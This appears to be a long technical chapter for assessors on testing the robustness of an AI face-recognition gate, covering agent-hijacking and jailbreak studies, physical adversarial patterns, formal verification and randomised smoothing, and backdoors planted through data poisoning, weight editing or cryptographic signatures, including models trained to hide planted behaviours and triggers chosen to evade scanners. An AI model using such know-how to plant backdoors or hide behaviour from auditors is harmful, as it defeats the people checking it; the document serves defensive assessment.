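A 2026 contest tested whether attackers could hijack an agent without the user noticing. Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 3% of all attempts succeeded, but these 8,648 successes averaged almost 19 per participant, so an assessor who saw only the 3% might underestimate how often participants succeeded.

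Expert time is often a better measure than the number of attempts. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute said it had found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But they were becoming harder to find. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than 7 hours in another released six months later.

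This is about 40 times as much work, and reporting only "jailbreak found" for both models would have hidden the improvement. Seven hours is still less than a working day for an expert.

### Physical attacks

A search on a computer produces an image file, but the attacker at the gate needs a printed shirt. Printing changes the colours, the fabric folds, and the camera sees the pattern from different distances and in different light. These changes can make an attack fail. In 2017, Jiajun Lu and colleagues photographed altered stop signs from different distances and angles, and the network that the alterations were meant to fool still recognised most of the photographs correctly.

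Attackers can plan for such changes. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues designed their black and white road-sign stickers to work under varied conditions. The stickers fooled the classifier in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

Athalye and colleagues describe a general method for this, called expectation over transformation. Instead of maximising the error for one picture, the search maximises the average error over many random versions of it:

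$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(\theta,\,t(x+\delta),\,y)\big].$$

Each *t* is a transformation from a set *T*, such as a rotation, a shadow or a change of distance. If the laboratory prints a pattern optimised for a single picture and the gate rejects it, that is little evidence that the gate would reject a pattern designed to work under realistic folds and lighting. The assessor should therefore ask which transformations the search included.

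An average over all conditions can also mislead, because an attacker can choose when to attack. The gate's pattern might work on 60% of attempts in low evening sun and on 10% at other times. If a fifth of the trials took place in evening sun, the overall rate would still be 20%, but an attacker who knew to wait for those conditions would succeed three times as often.

Finding the worst conditions takes many trials. If the laboratory spreads 100 trials over 20 combinations of lighting, distance and wearer, each combination gets only five. A combination in which the pattern works 40% of the time would then have about an 8% chance of showing no successes. The highest of the 20 success rates is also likely to be partly luck. A good compromise is to try all the combinations briefly, then repeat the worst few with fresh trials and report only the new results for those.

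The laboratory should run all these trials on the complete gate, including any liveness check.

### A checklist for the assessor

| Question | A weak answer | A good answer for the gate |
|---|---|---|
| What access did the testers have? | "We tested it as a black box" | Full access to the model, then a separate test from outside |
| Did they adapt the attack to the defence? | They ran a standard toolkit | They studied the design and changed the attack after each failure |
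| How large was the budget? | A number of search steps | Expert days, computing time, printed patterns and attempts at the gate |
| How did success grow with effort? | One rate at the end | The best result after a day, a week and a month |
| Who did the testing? | The team that built the defence | Outsiders whose fee doesn't depend on the result |
| Would they have found a real weakness? | Nobody checked | They found most of the weaknesses planted in a second gate |

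Testers should plot the success of their best attack against the effort spent searching. If they found their first working pattern on the second day and a better one every week after that, the search was probably still far from the worst attack when the money ran out. If the best result stopped improving after a week, even though the testers tried several new ideas, the assessor can have more confidence in the search. But a single method that has stopped improving may be stuck, as can happen with a fixed step size.

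Outsiders should test the defence because its designers tend to test for the attacks they had in mind when they built it. The outsiders should still be able to question the designers, whose knowledge is valuable. Tramèr and colleagues offered their code or examples to the designers of all 13 defences they attacked. Every team confirmed that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply. A manufacturer should have the same chance to check a result before the assessor relies on it.

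### How much a failed search proves

A tester can break a defence with one successful attack. Showing that no attack works is much harder, and a search can't do it for most large networks. A search that finds no attack can still be evidence against a weakness, and a better search gives stronger evidence.

Let π be the probability, before the search, that the gate has a serious weakness of the kind the testers are looking for. Let *d* be the probability that they would find it if it exists. If they find nothing, the probability that the weakness exists is

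$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)}.$$

| Chance that the search would find a weakness | Remaining probability, if it was 50% before | Remaining probability, if it was 90% before |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 89% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

If a search had only a 10% chance of finding a weakness, finding nothing hardly changes the probability that one exists. The starting probability matters just as much. Tramèr and colleagues defeated all 13 defences they attacked, and Nasr and colleagues seriously weakened all 12 that they attacked. These samples may not be typical of commercial products, but for a new and untested defence, a 90% starting probability of a weakness seems more reasonable than 50%. If a search with a 90% chance of finding the weakness then found nothing, the odds that the defence has one would still be close to even.

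The assessor can use planted weaknesses to estimate *d*. The manufacturer could supply a second gate with ten different weaknesses, including the known printed pattern, and not tell the testers what they are. If the testers find nine, the estimate is 90%, but with only ten weaknesses the true figure could plausibly be as low as 61%. The planted weaknesses may also be easier to find than real ones, particularly if the manufacturer chose them. It would be better for the assessor to choose them and to include some that earlier testers missed.

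A search that finds no attack is evidence only about the kind of attack it covered. If the testers allowed changes of only up to 8 on the brightness scale, they have learned almost nothing about bold patterns on shirts. The evidence also weakens with time, because a new method in 2028 may expose weaknesses that a thorough search in 2026 missed. The manufacturer should keep the models, patterns and test equipment so that the laboratory can repeat the search when better methods appear.

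## Proving that no attack exists within stated limits

When a search finds no attack, a better search might still find one. For some systems, a program can settle this for every change to the input within a stated limit. It either proves that none of these changes alters the model's answer or produces one that does. Robustness proved this way is called certified robustness.

Let *f*(*x*) be the model's answer to input *x*, *D* the distance between two inputs and ε the limit. The proof establishes that

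$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } D(x,x')\le\epsilon.$$

For example, *x* might be a photograph of a stranger whom the gate refuses. The proof shows that the gate also refuses every altered version within the limit, including versions that no tester would have tried. It does not show that the original answer is right. If the gate instead mistakes the stranger for an employee, the proof shows only that it makes the same mistake on every altered version within the limit.

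This kind of proof is local, so it does not cover another stranger, or the same stranger standing a step closer to the camera. A proof over an operating range covers every input in a region that engineers have described, such as all positions of another aircraft within a certain distance.

Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) write in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* that a certifiable aircraft system would need to be robust for all inputs. They see two obstacles. The methods for proving robustness scale poorly to large vision networks, and many desirable properties, such as working in any weather, are difficult or impossible to specify formally. The gate has the second problem too, since nobody can write a formula that separates all pictures of strangers from all pictures of employees.

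### A proof on a tiny network

Suppose a toy gate sees only two pixels, with brightness *x*₁ and *x*₂ between 0 and 1. It calculates two hidden values and adds them:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_2-x_1),\qquad s=h_1+h_2.$$

The function max(0, ·), called a ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and is common in neural networks. The gate opens if the score *s* is above 0.3. A stranger's picture has both pixels at 0.5, so the score is 0 and the gate stays shut. Can an attacker open it by changing each pixel by at most 0.1?

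Bound-based verification carries a range of possible values through the network:

1. Each pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. Each difference, *x*₁ − *x*₂ or *x*₂ − *x*₁, lies between −0.2 and 0.2.
3. Each hidden value therefore lies between 0 and 0.2.
4. The score lies between 0 and 0.4.

Since 0.4 is above 0.3, this method proves nothing. It is too pessimistic because it allows for both hidden values reaching 0.2 together, which is impossible because each pixel would have to be brighter than the other.

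Exact verification splits the problem into cases. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, then *h*₂ is zero and the score is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 0.2. If *x*₁ is smaller, *h*₁ is zero and the score is again at most 0.2. Every allowed picture falls into one of these cases, so the gate stays shut.

| Largest change to each pixel | Upper bound on the score | True highest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
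| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Both methods prove that the gate stays shut |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Only the exact method proves it |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | The exact method finds an attack, with pixels at 0.7 and 0.3 |

A missing proof is not evidence of an attack, because the calculated bounds on the network's outputs may be too loose. Exact methods can in principle always determine whether an attack exists, but a network with *n* ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases. Leading tools calculate bounds first and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

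### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Its prototype used a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which could be replaced by 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, including the other aircraft's distance and speed. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those could not rule out bad advice in situations between the simulated ones.

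*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked the networks by extending the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. The program lets a ReLU temporarily have the wrong value and then repairs it. It splits a ReLU into cases only after five repairs, so it never had to work through anywhere near 2³⁰⁰ cases.

The program proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in two situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. These proofs took about 11 hours in total. The program proved another property for 41 networks but ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input on which one network contradicted the original table, an error that simulations had already suggested.

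These proofs cover whole regions of inputs, so they hold whether chance or an attacker produces the input. But they concern only the network's advice. If an attacker feeds the aircraft a false position, the network may give advice that suits the false position rather than the real one.

Katz and colleagues also tried to prove robustness around each of five inputs. Around one, the program found an attack with changes of up to 0.05 and proved that none exists with changes of up to 0.025. Around another, a proof for changes of up to 0.01 took six seconds, while one for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours. They could prove robustness around all inputs at once only for small networks.

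### What verification tools can do in 2026

Verification has become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The networks ranged from about 100 to 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the main track, the winning tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the test sets.

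| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Violation found | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 62% |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 80% |

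The tool had less than two minutes for each ACAS Xu question. A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard the questions about it are to settle. The transformers are tiny compared with VGG-16, yet more than a third of the questions about them remained open. For every traffic-sign question that the tool settled, it found an attack.

These shares do not predict how often a proof would succeed for a commercial product. The organisers of some test sets had removed easy questions, and some of the 18 questions about VGG-16 covered changes to only one pixel.

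For text, the competition used small networks that sort sentences, for example to recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The tools then check every point in a box that encloses the numbers for several rewordings of the sentence. The winner proved 418 of these 1,080 boxes safe and found violations in the other 662. A proof covers only the small network's behaviour inside the box, and a new rewording could produce numbers outside it.

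Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, compared with 123 for the winner. ACT's results may be correct, but the organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to supply proofs that others can check.

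Many methods also assume exact arithmetic, but the installed system rounds its calculations, so a proof may not apply to it. An assessor should therefore ask for results from two independent tools and be wary of proofs that hold only by a tiny margin.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior. It turns any classifier into a new one that answers by vote:

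1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every pixel.
2. Let the original model classify each copy.
3. Give the most common answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the input without changing the vote. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p_A* the probability of the top answer on a noisy copy, and *p_B* the probability of the runner-up. The radius is

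$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With only two answers, such as "open" and "stay shut", this becomes σΦ⁻¹(*p_A*). If σ is 0.5 and "stay shut" wins at least 99% of noisy copies, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The proof works because changing the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the new cloud still overlaps the old one. In the worst case, a change of size *d* reduces the top answer's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − *d*/σ). When *d* reaches 1.16, this share falls to 50%, and the vote can change.

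The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a radius of 1.16 allows a change of about 30 in each of 100 colour values, or about 9 in each of 1,000. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 pixel picture, each can change by less than one step.

The 99% must be a lower bound on the true probability. If 99 of 100 copies agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 91%, and the radius falls to 0.67. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Each large photograph took 110 seconds. The table shows their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

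| Radius | Correct with a proof | Correct on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues improved on these figures, reaching 71% at radius 0.5, by placing an existing noise-removal model in front of an existing classifier. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) explains that this approach, called denoised smoothing, avoids training the classifier from scratch.

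The certificate applies only to the voting system, so the manufacturer would have to install that system in every gate. An attacker could also alter a picture to bring the vote close to a tie, so that the system declines to answer. A gate that stays shut in such cases would keep intruders out, but might also block a fire crew.

### Why certified accuracy is still an average

Cohen and colleagues define certified accuracy at a given radius as the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly and whose classification is proven not to change within that radius. The published percentage is an average over inputs, although each proof covers the worst case around a single input.

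Suppose the gate has a certified accuracy of 95% on photographs of strangers. Attackers may look for people like the other 5%. If each person independently has a 5% chance of lacking a proof, a group of 20 potential intruders has a 64% chance of including at least one such person. One person can also produce many pictures by turning their head or waiting for the light to change.

When a tool doesn't prove that an input withstands attack, it may have found an attack or run out of time. Ladner and colleagues report on a model for classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, trained to make proofs easier. It classified 57.2% of unaltered images correctly. The tool proved that 35.5% of images would still be classified correctly after any change of up to 8 in their pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 255, and it ran out of time on 1.3%. So for at least 20% of all images, the model classified the original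 correctly but the tool found an attack. For a wider model and changes of up to 2, timeouts could explain more than half of the missing proofs.

The assessor should ask what share of inputs have a proof that no attack exists within the stated limits, what share have a known attack, and what share have neither. Testers can then concentrate their search on the last group.

Training a model for proofs can also make it much less accurate on ordinary inputs. The model trained for proofs gets 57% of these photographs right when they are unaltered. The highest-ranked model on RobustBench has no comparable proof, but it gets more than 57% right even under attack with the same limit of 8, so a gate manufacturer could reasonably prefer it.

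The gate could instead calculate a proof for each new picture and open only if the proven radius is large enough. If a stranger's altered picture passed this check and the alteration were smaller than the radius, the gate would also have accepted the unaltered picture, so the alteration would not have helped the stranger. However, processing 100,000 noisy copies of each person's picture would cause long queues at the gate.

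Some mathematical guarantees cover only average error. Vidot and colleagues describe generalisation bounds, which limit how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on all data from the same source. Anyone who cites a "provable guarantee" in an approval file should state which kind it is, because a generalisation bound does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

### Probabilistic robustness

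Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed a standard between the average and the worst case in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022). It requires the model to give the correct answer *y* for most small changes δ, instead of all of them:

$$\Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]\ge 1-\rho.$$

ρ is the share of changes that are allowed to cause an error. Robey and colleagues argue that requiring a system to withstand every possible change can be too conservative and reduce ordinary accuracy too much when only a tiny share of changes causes errors.

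This standard is sensible for dust, scratches and sensor noise, which are not chosen to be the worst case. It is much weaker against attackers. If ρ is 1%, someone with a software copy of the gate may need only about 100 random tries to find a change that works, and a directed search would usually be faster.

Randomised smoothing uses a similar fact, that 99% of noisy copies of a picture get the same answer, to give a guarantee for the worst case. This works because the method takes a majority vote, which the few bad copies lose. A gate that decides from a single picture takes no vote, so it lacks this protection.

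### The objection that real attackers make large changes

Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that real attackers seldom need to keep their changes too small to notice. The printed pattern is a good example. Suppose it covers 10,000 pixels of the camera picture and changes each of their three colour values by 100 on the scale from 0 to 255. Its distance from the original picture is then

$$\frac{100}{255}\times\sqrt{30{,}000}\approx 68,$$

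almost 60 times the radius of 1.16. With 100,000 noisy copies, smoothing can prove a radius of at most about four times the noise level. To cover the pattern, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 17 times the difference between black and white, and no face would remain visible.

Even a proof for each new picture would not help, because the gate might accept the pattern with a large proven radius. In 2020, Amin Ghiasi, Ali Shafahi and Tom Goldstein showed this with certified image classifiers. They made large but smooth changes to images, which people hardly noticed, and the classifiers gave wrong answers with valid-looking certificates.

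Defenders of small-change proofs can reply that the proofs are a minimum test. If an invisible change to the input can open the gate, the manufacturer has a problem even if real attackers would prefer another method. This is a good reason to reject a model that fails the test, but only a weak reason to approve one that passes.

Proofs can also cover other kinds of change. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that researchers have extended smoothing to regions of other shapes. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool proved 93 of the 100 cases in a test set on camera movement, but the movements were minute, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Another test set uses a second network to generate slanted handwritten digits, so its proofs are only as realistic as that network's images.

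Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed a method in 2020 that is better suited to the printed pattern. The model classifies each narrow band of the picture separately, and each result counts as one vote. Suppose there are 224 bands, each 19 pixel columns wide, starting at successive columns and wrapping around the edge. A pattern 32 columns wide touches at most 50 bands. If "stay shut" leads by more than 100 votes, no pattern of that width can open the gate, whatever its colours. But if the pattern is 94 columns wide, even a unanimous vote isn't enough for a proof, and a printed shirt could easily be that wide.

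The manufacturer could also crop the picture so that the matching model receives only the face. Pixels outside the crop then can't change the model's answer. But another program has to find the face first, and a face printed on the shirt might cause it to crop the wrong area. A useful proof would have to cover both programs.

Valentin objects that such proofs cover too little. That fairly describes most current methods when applied to the gate's printed pattern, but it is too pessimistic for systems like ACAS Xu, where a few numbers describe the whole situation and engineers can state what the network must never do.

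### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the international standard on using formal methods, such as the exact and bound-based verification above, to assess the robustness of neural networks. It covers how to choose, apply and manage these methods over a system's life. The user must first describe the set of inputs that the proof will apply to. The standard then addresses properties such as whether the answer stays the same across that set and how much the output varies.

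The methodology does not set how large a change a product must withstand or what share of inputs needs a proof. The gate's manufacturer could follow it and still prove only that changing each pixel by one brightness step doesn't open the gate. The assessor should therefore check which inputs and changes the manufacturer chose, and whether the proof covers the software and settings installed at the plants.

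## Looking for attacks planted during training

Searches and proofs mostly deal with unintended weaknesses. Someone who can influence a model's training or alter the finished model file can also plant a weakness on purpose. Such a weakness is called a backdoor, and its trigger can be an input that only the attacker would think to try.

### How a backdoor could get into the gate

Suppose the manufacturer trains the face-matching model on pairs of photographs, each labelled "same person" or "different people". A contractor who prepares the data adds a few hundred pairs of different people in which one person wears a pin with a certain pattern of coloured dots, and labels them "same person". The model can fit these pairs most easily by treating the pin as a sign of a match. The pin appears in no other photographs, so the model can still learn to compare ordinary faces correctly. Anybody who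 wears the pin will then pass as an employee at all 200 plants.

Attackers can also target the liveness check. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes poisoned training data that make a liveness check accept a specific kind of fake as a live person. The intruder would still need an employee's photograph, but a clean face-matching model would not stop the attack, because the photograph does show an employee.

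An attacker who can access the finished model may not need the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. The report describes a method that edits a language model's weights directly, using only 15 ordinary examples and their poisoned counterparts. In many cases the trigger worked almost every time, and ordinary performance hardly changed.

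Suppose the pin's pattern appears by chance with one in every trillion faces. The chance that 30,000 random trials include it is 30,000 × 10⁻¹², or about 3 in 100 million. Although the contractor gets in every time by wearing the pin, the pattern would appear by accident only about once in 27,000 years, even with 36.5 million passages a year.

A backdoor is the clearest case of a rare severe failure because the attacker makes it rare on purpose, by choosing a trigger that ordinary tests won't contain. Good test results then help to hide the backdoor. The printed pattern, by contrast, exploits an accidental quirk, which better training might remove.

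### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that inspection can't find certain backdoors. They are undetectable in the sense that no efficient program, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model, can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. The proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as that no efficient program can forge a digital signature or solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

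One of their methods works on any model. The attacker makes the model check each input for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can verify. An input with a valid signature hidden in its small details gets whatever answer the attacker wants. In their example, a company that trains a bank's loan model sells applicants tiny changes to their forms, such as in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantee approval. Inspectors who lack the key and can only query the tampered model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. This guarantee does not extend to inspectors who can look inside the model.

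Another method hides a backdoor even from inspectors who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the program uses. The proof that inspectors cannot detect the backdoor covers two simple kinds of model, one of which is a network with a single hidden layer. It does not cover the deep networks normally used for face recognition, and whether similar backdoors are possible in those networks is an open question.

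| Inspection | Signature backdoor, any model | Random-number backdoor, two simple kinds of model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on fresh test data | Can't find it | Can't find it |
| Queries that the inspector chooses | Can't find it | Can't find it |
| Examination of weights and training data | No guarantee either way | Can't find it |
| A little further training | Can fail to remove it | Open question |

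The result also limits certified robustness. If somebody can plant an undetectable backdoor through a training method that normally produces robust models, no efficient tool can certify all the robust models and reject all the tampered ones. A completed proof for a picture still holds, so no backdoor can work on that picture within the proven limit. The result covers only efficient tools, so it doesn't rule out exact proofs on small networks, which may take exponentially long.

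The signature method suits loan forms better than the gate because someone standing in front of a camera can't control the exact value of each pixel, although someone who feeds images directly into the system could. The assessor therefore shouldn't assume that every backdoor in the gate would be impossible to find, but a clean inspection still can't rule one out.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

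In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose removing backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y* safely, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two answers, which cancels out *u*. The numbers wrap around, as on a clock, so each input looks random. If the errors are independent, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. The majority answer from 101 repetitions is right about 99% of the time, even if the program always fails when given *x* + *y* directly.

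The same approach works on a machine-learning model, even if the defender doesn't trust it, as long as the defender knows that the true answers have a suitable structure, such as being close to a linear function or a polynomial of the inputs. Nobody knows of such a structure for judging whether two photographs show the same person, so the method can't yet clean the gate's model.

The method of Goldwasser and colleagues runs the model on inputs that each look like an ordinary random input, where the model is usually right. Randomised smoothing is not a good substitute, because it runs the model on noisy copies of a single picture, and an attacker can plant wrong answers for all of them.

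Developers mostly try to remove backdoors by retraining. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. An average can mislead here too. Their programme's main score for removal multiplies the share of attack success removed by the share of ordinary accuracy kept. If retraining reduced the pin's success rate from 100% to 20% and the gate's accuracy from 99% to 98%, the score would be a respectable 79%, but the pin would still open the gate one time in five.

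### What an attacker can do with data alone

An attacker who controls only the labels of some training data has less power than one who controls the whole training process. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if poisoned examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. An attacker limited to poisoning therefore cannot plant a trigger that is too complex for the defender to learn.

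However, the defender needs examples already labelled as containing the trigger or not, and the assessor usually has none before an incident. The result is still a reason to worry more about a supplier that delivers a finished model than about one that only labels photographs.

The attacker may need surprisingly little data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document consisted of the start of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish, to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

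With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

A percentage is therefore a poor measure of how safe a data set is. The largest data set had 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or about 155 million documents if all were as long as the poisoned ones. A developer who could vouch for 99.99% of them would still have 15,500 left unchecked. An inspector who read 10,000 documents at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

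Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the number of clean examples, which they increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

Planting a more complicated behaviour than writing gibberish may take more documents. The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a chatbot, and in a related experiment further training on clean text weakened the backdoor. The study also assumed that the attacker could get the documents into the training data. The figure of 250 applies to language models, so the gate's manufacturer can't use it to estimate how many photographs an attacker would need.

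### How well detection works

Most recent detection methods are for language models. Trigger reconstruction tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise poisoned examples:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue in 510 different ways. Some of the results repeat poisoned training examples.
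2. Collect the phrases that keep recurring.
3. Score each phrase by how strongly it changes the model's internal attention and its answers.
4. Test the ten best phrases to see whether one of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In one small model, a single piece of a five-piece trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Other methods use different evidence. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed the weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) looks for unusual internal activity while the model processes an input. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) uses only the model's answers, feeding them back in as new inputs to try to find the trigger.

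Auditing exercises test more broadly whether an investigator can work out what somebody has hidden in a model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses.

| Method | What it judges | Planted cases found | False alarms |
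|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction, Bullwinkel and colleagues | A model | 36 of 41 with a fixed output, 5 of 6 that write insecure code | 0 of 13 |
| Weight changes, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | A model | 50 of 50 | 0 of 6 after a correction, 2 of 6 before |
| Internal activity, *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* | An input | 92.4% in one task, 100% in another | 9.93% and 2.6% |
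| Feeding answers back, *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | One round of questioning | 2.16% | 0.17% |
| AI investigator, Sheshadri and colleagues | A model, with ten guesses | 35.5% with chat alone, 58.0% with the best tool | Not part of the score |

An assessor can't choose a method by comparing figures alone, because the figures measure different things. Feeding answers back finds the trigger 2.16% of the time in a single round. If rounds were independent, 100 of them would find it about 89% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm on about 16% of clean models. For methods that check inputs, false alarms add up in daily use. With 500 people a day at each gate, a false-alarm rate of 2.6% would mean 13 false alarms per gate.

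The samples of clean models are also small. Finding no false alarms in 13 models is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. Such a figure can change with how the models were trained. The weight method wrongly flagged two clean models because their training used a lower learning rate (smaller adjustments at each step), and the researchers had to rescale the measurements to correct this.

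The high detection rates mostly come from tests with fixed-phrase triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor triggered by a meaning, in this case an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. An attacker who knows about the scanner could therefore choose such a trigger.

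The low scores in the auditing exercise may be partly due to behaviours that were not planted successfully. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models from a smaller version of the collection, and only seven clearly showed the intended behaviour. Its method worked on all seven. An assessor who uses planted flaws to judge a testing team should first check that the flaws work and include some clean models to measure false alarms.

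A manufacturer can also watch for triggers while the system is in use. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a small model to predict what the main model will write, and treats unusual disagreement as a warning. In its main experiments, at most 0.3% of triggered queries looked normal by this test. However, if both models have the same backdoor, their outputs agree and there may be no warning, so getting them from different suppliers would be sensible.

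Reese and colleagues found that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach in their programme, but that methods built for images often failed on language. They also found "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns by accident and that an attacker can exploit like a planted trigger. The gate's printed pattern may be a natural trojan. Finding a working trigger therefore doesn't prove sabotage, but the manufacturer has to fix the weakness either way.

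### Evidence that has to come from outside the test

Tests can miss a backdoor, so the assessor also needs evidence about how the manufacturer made the model and who had access to it. Article 15(5) of the AI Act mentions poisoning, which gives the assessor a legal basis for requesting this evidence.

Records of data origin should show where each photograph came from, who labelled it and who changed it later. They let the manufacturer limit how many examples one contractor can add without a second person checking them, and that number can matter more than the contractor's share of the data. The records don't prove that a photograph is harmless, but if a contractor turns out to be dishonest, the manufacturer can use them to find every model trained on that contractor's photographs. Those photographs may also supply the labelled examples that Kaneko's defender needs to reconstruct the trigger.

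Manufacturers most need to control their suppliers when they buy a model or adapt a public one. The contract should require the supplier to name its own sources and hand over both the original model and the adapted one. Reese and colleagues explain that backdoors are much easier to detect when testers can compare a fine-tuned model with its source. The comparison helps only with backdoors added after the source model was made, and the source model may already contain one.

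If the supplier provides only computing power, the manufacturer can ask for proof that it ran the agreed training program correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the random numbers must come from the manufacturer or from several independent servers, or the supplier must prove that it drew them honestly. Proving that the training ran correctly takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and the proof is much less help if the manufacturer relies on the supplier's expertise to decide how to train the model.

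Signing a model guards against changes made after testing. The laboratory signs the exact file it tested, and each gate checks the signature before loading it. If somebody edits the weights on the update server, the check fails. But if the contractor's pin was already in the training data, the laboratory has signed a model with a backdoor. The manufacturer also has to guard the signing key, and each time it retrains the model, it needs new tests and a new signature.

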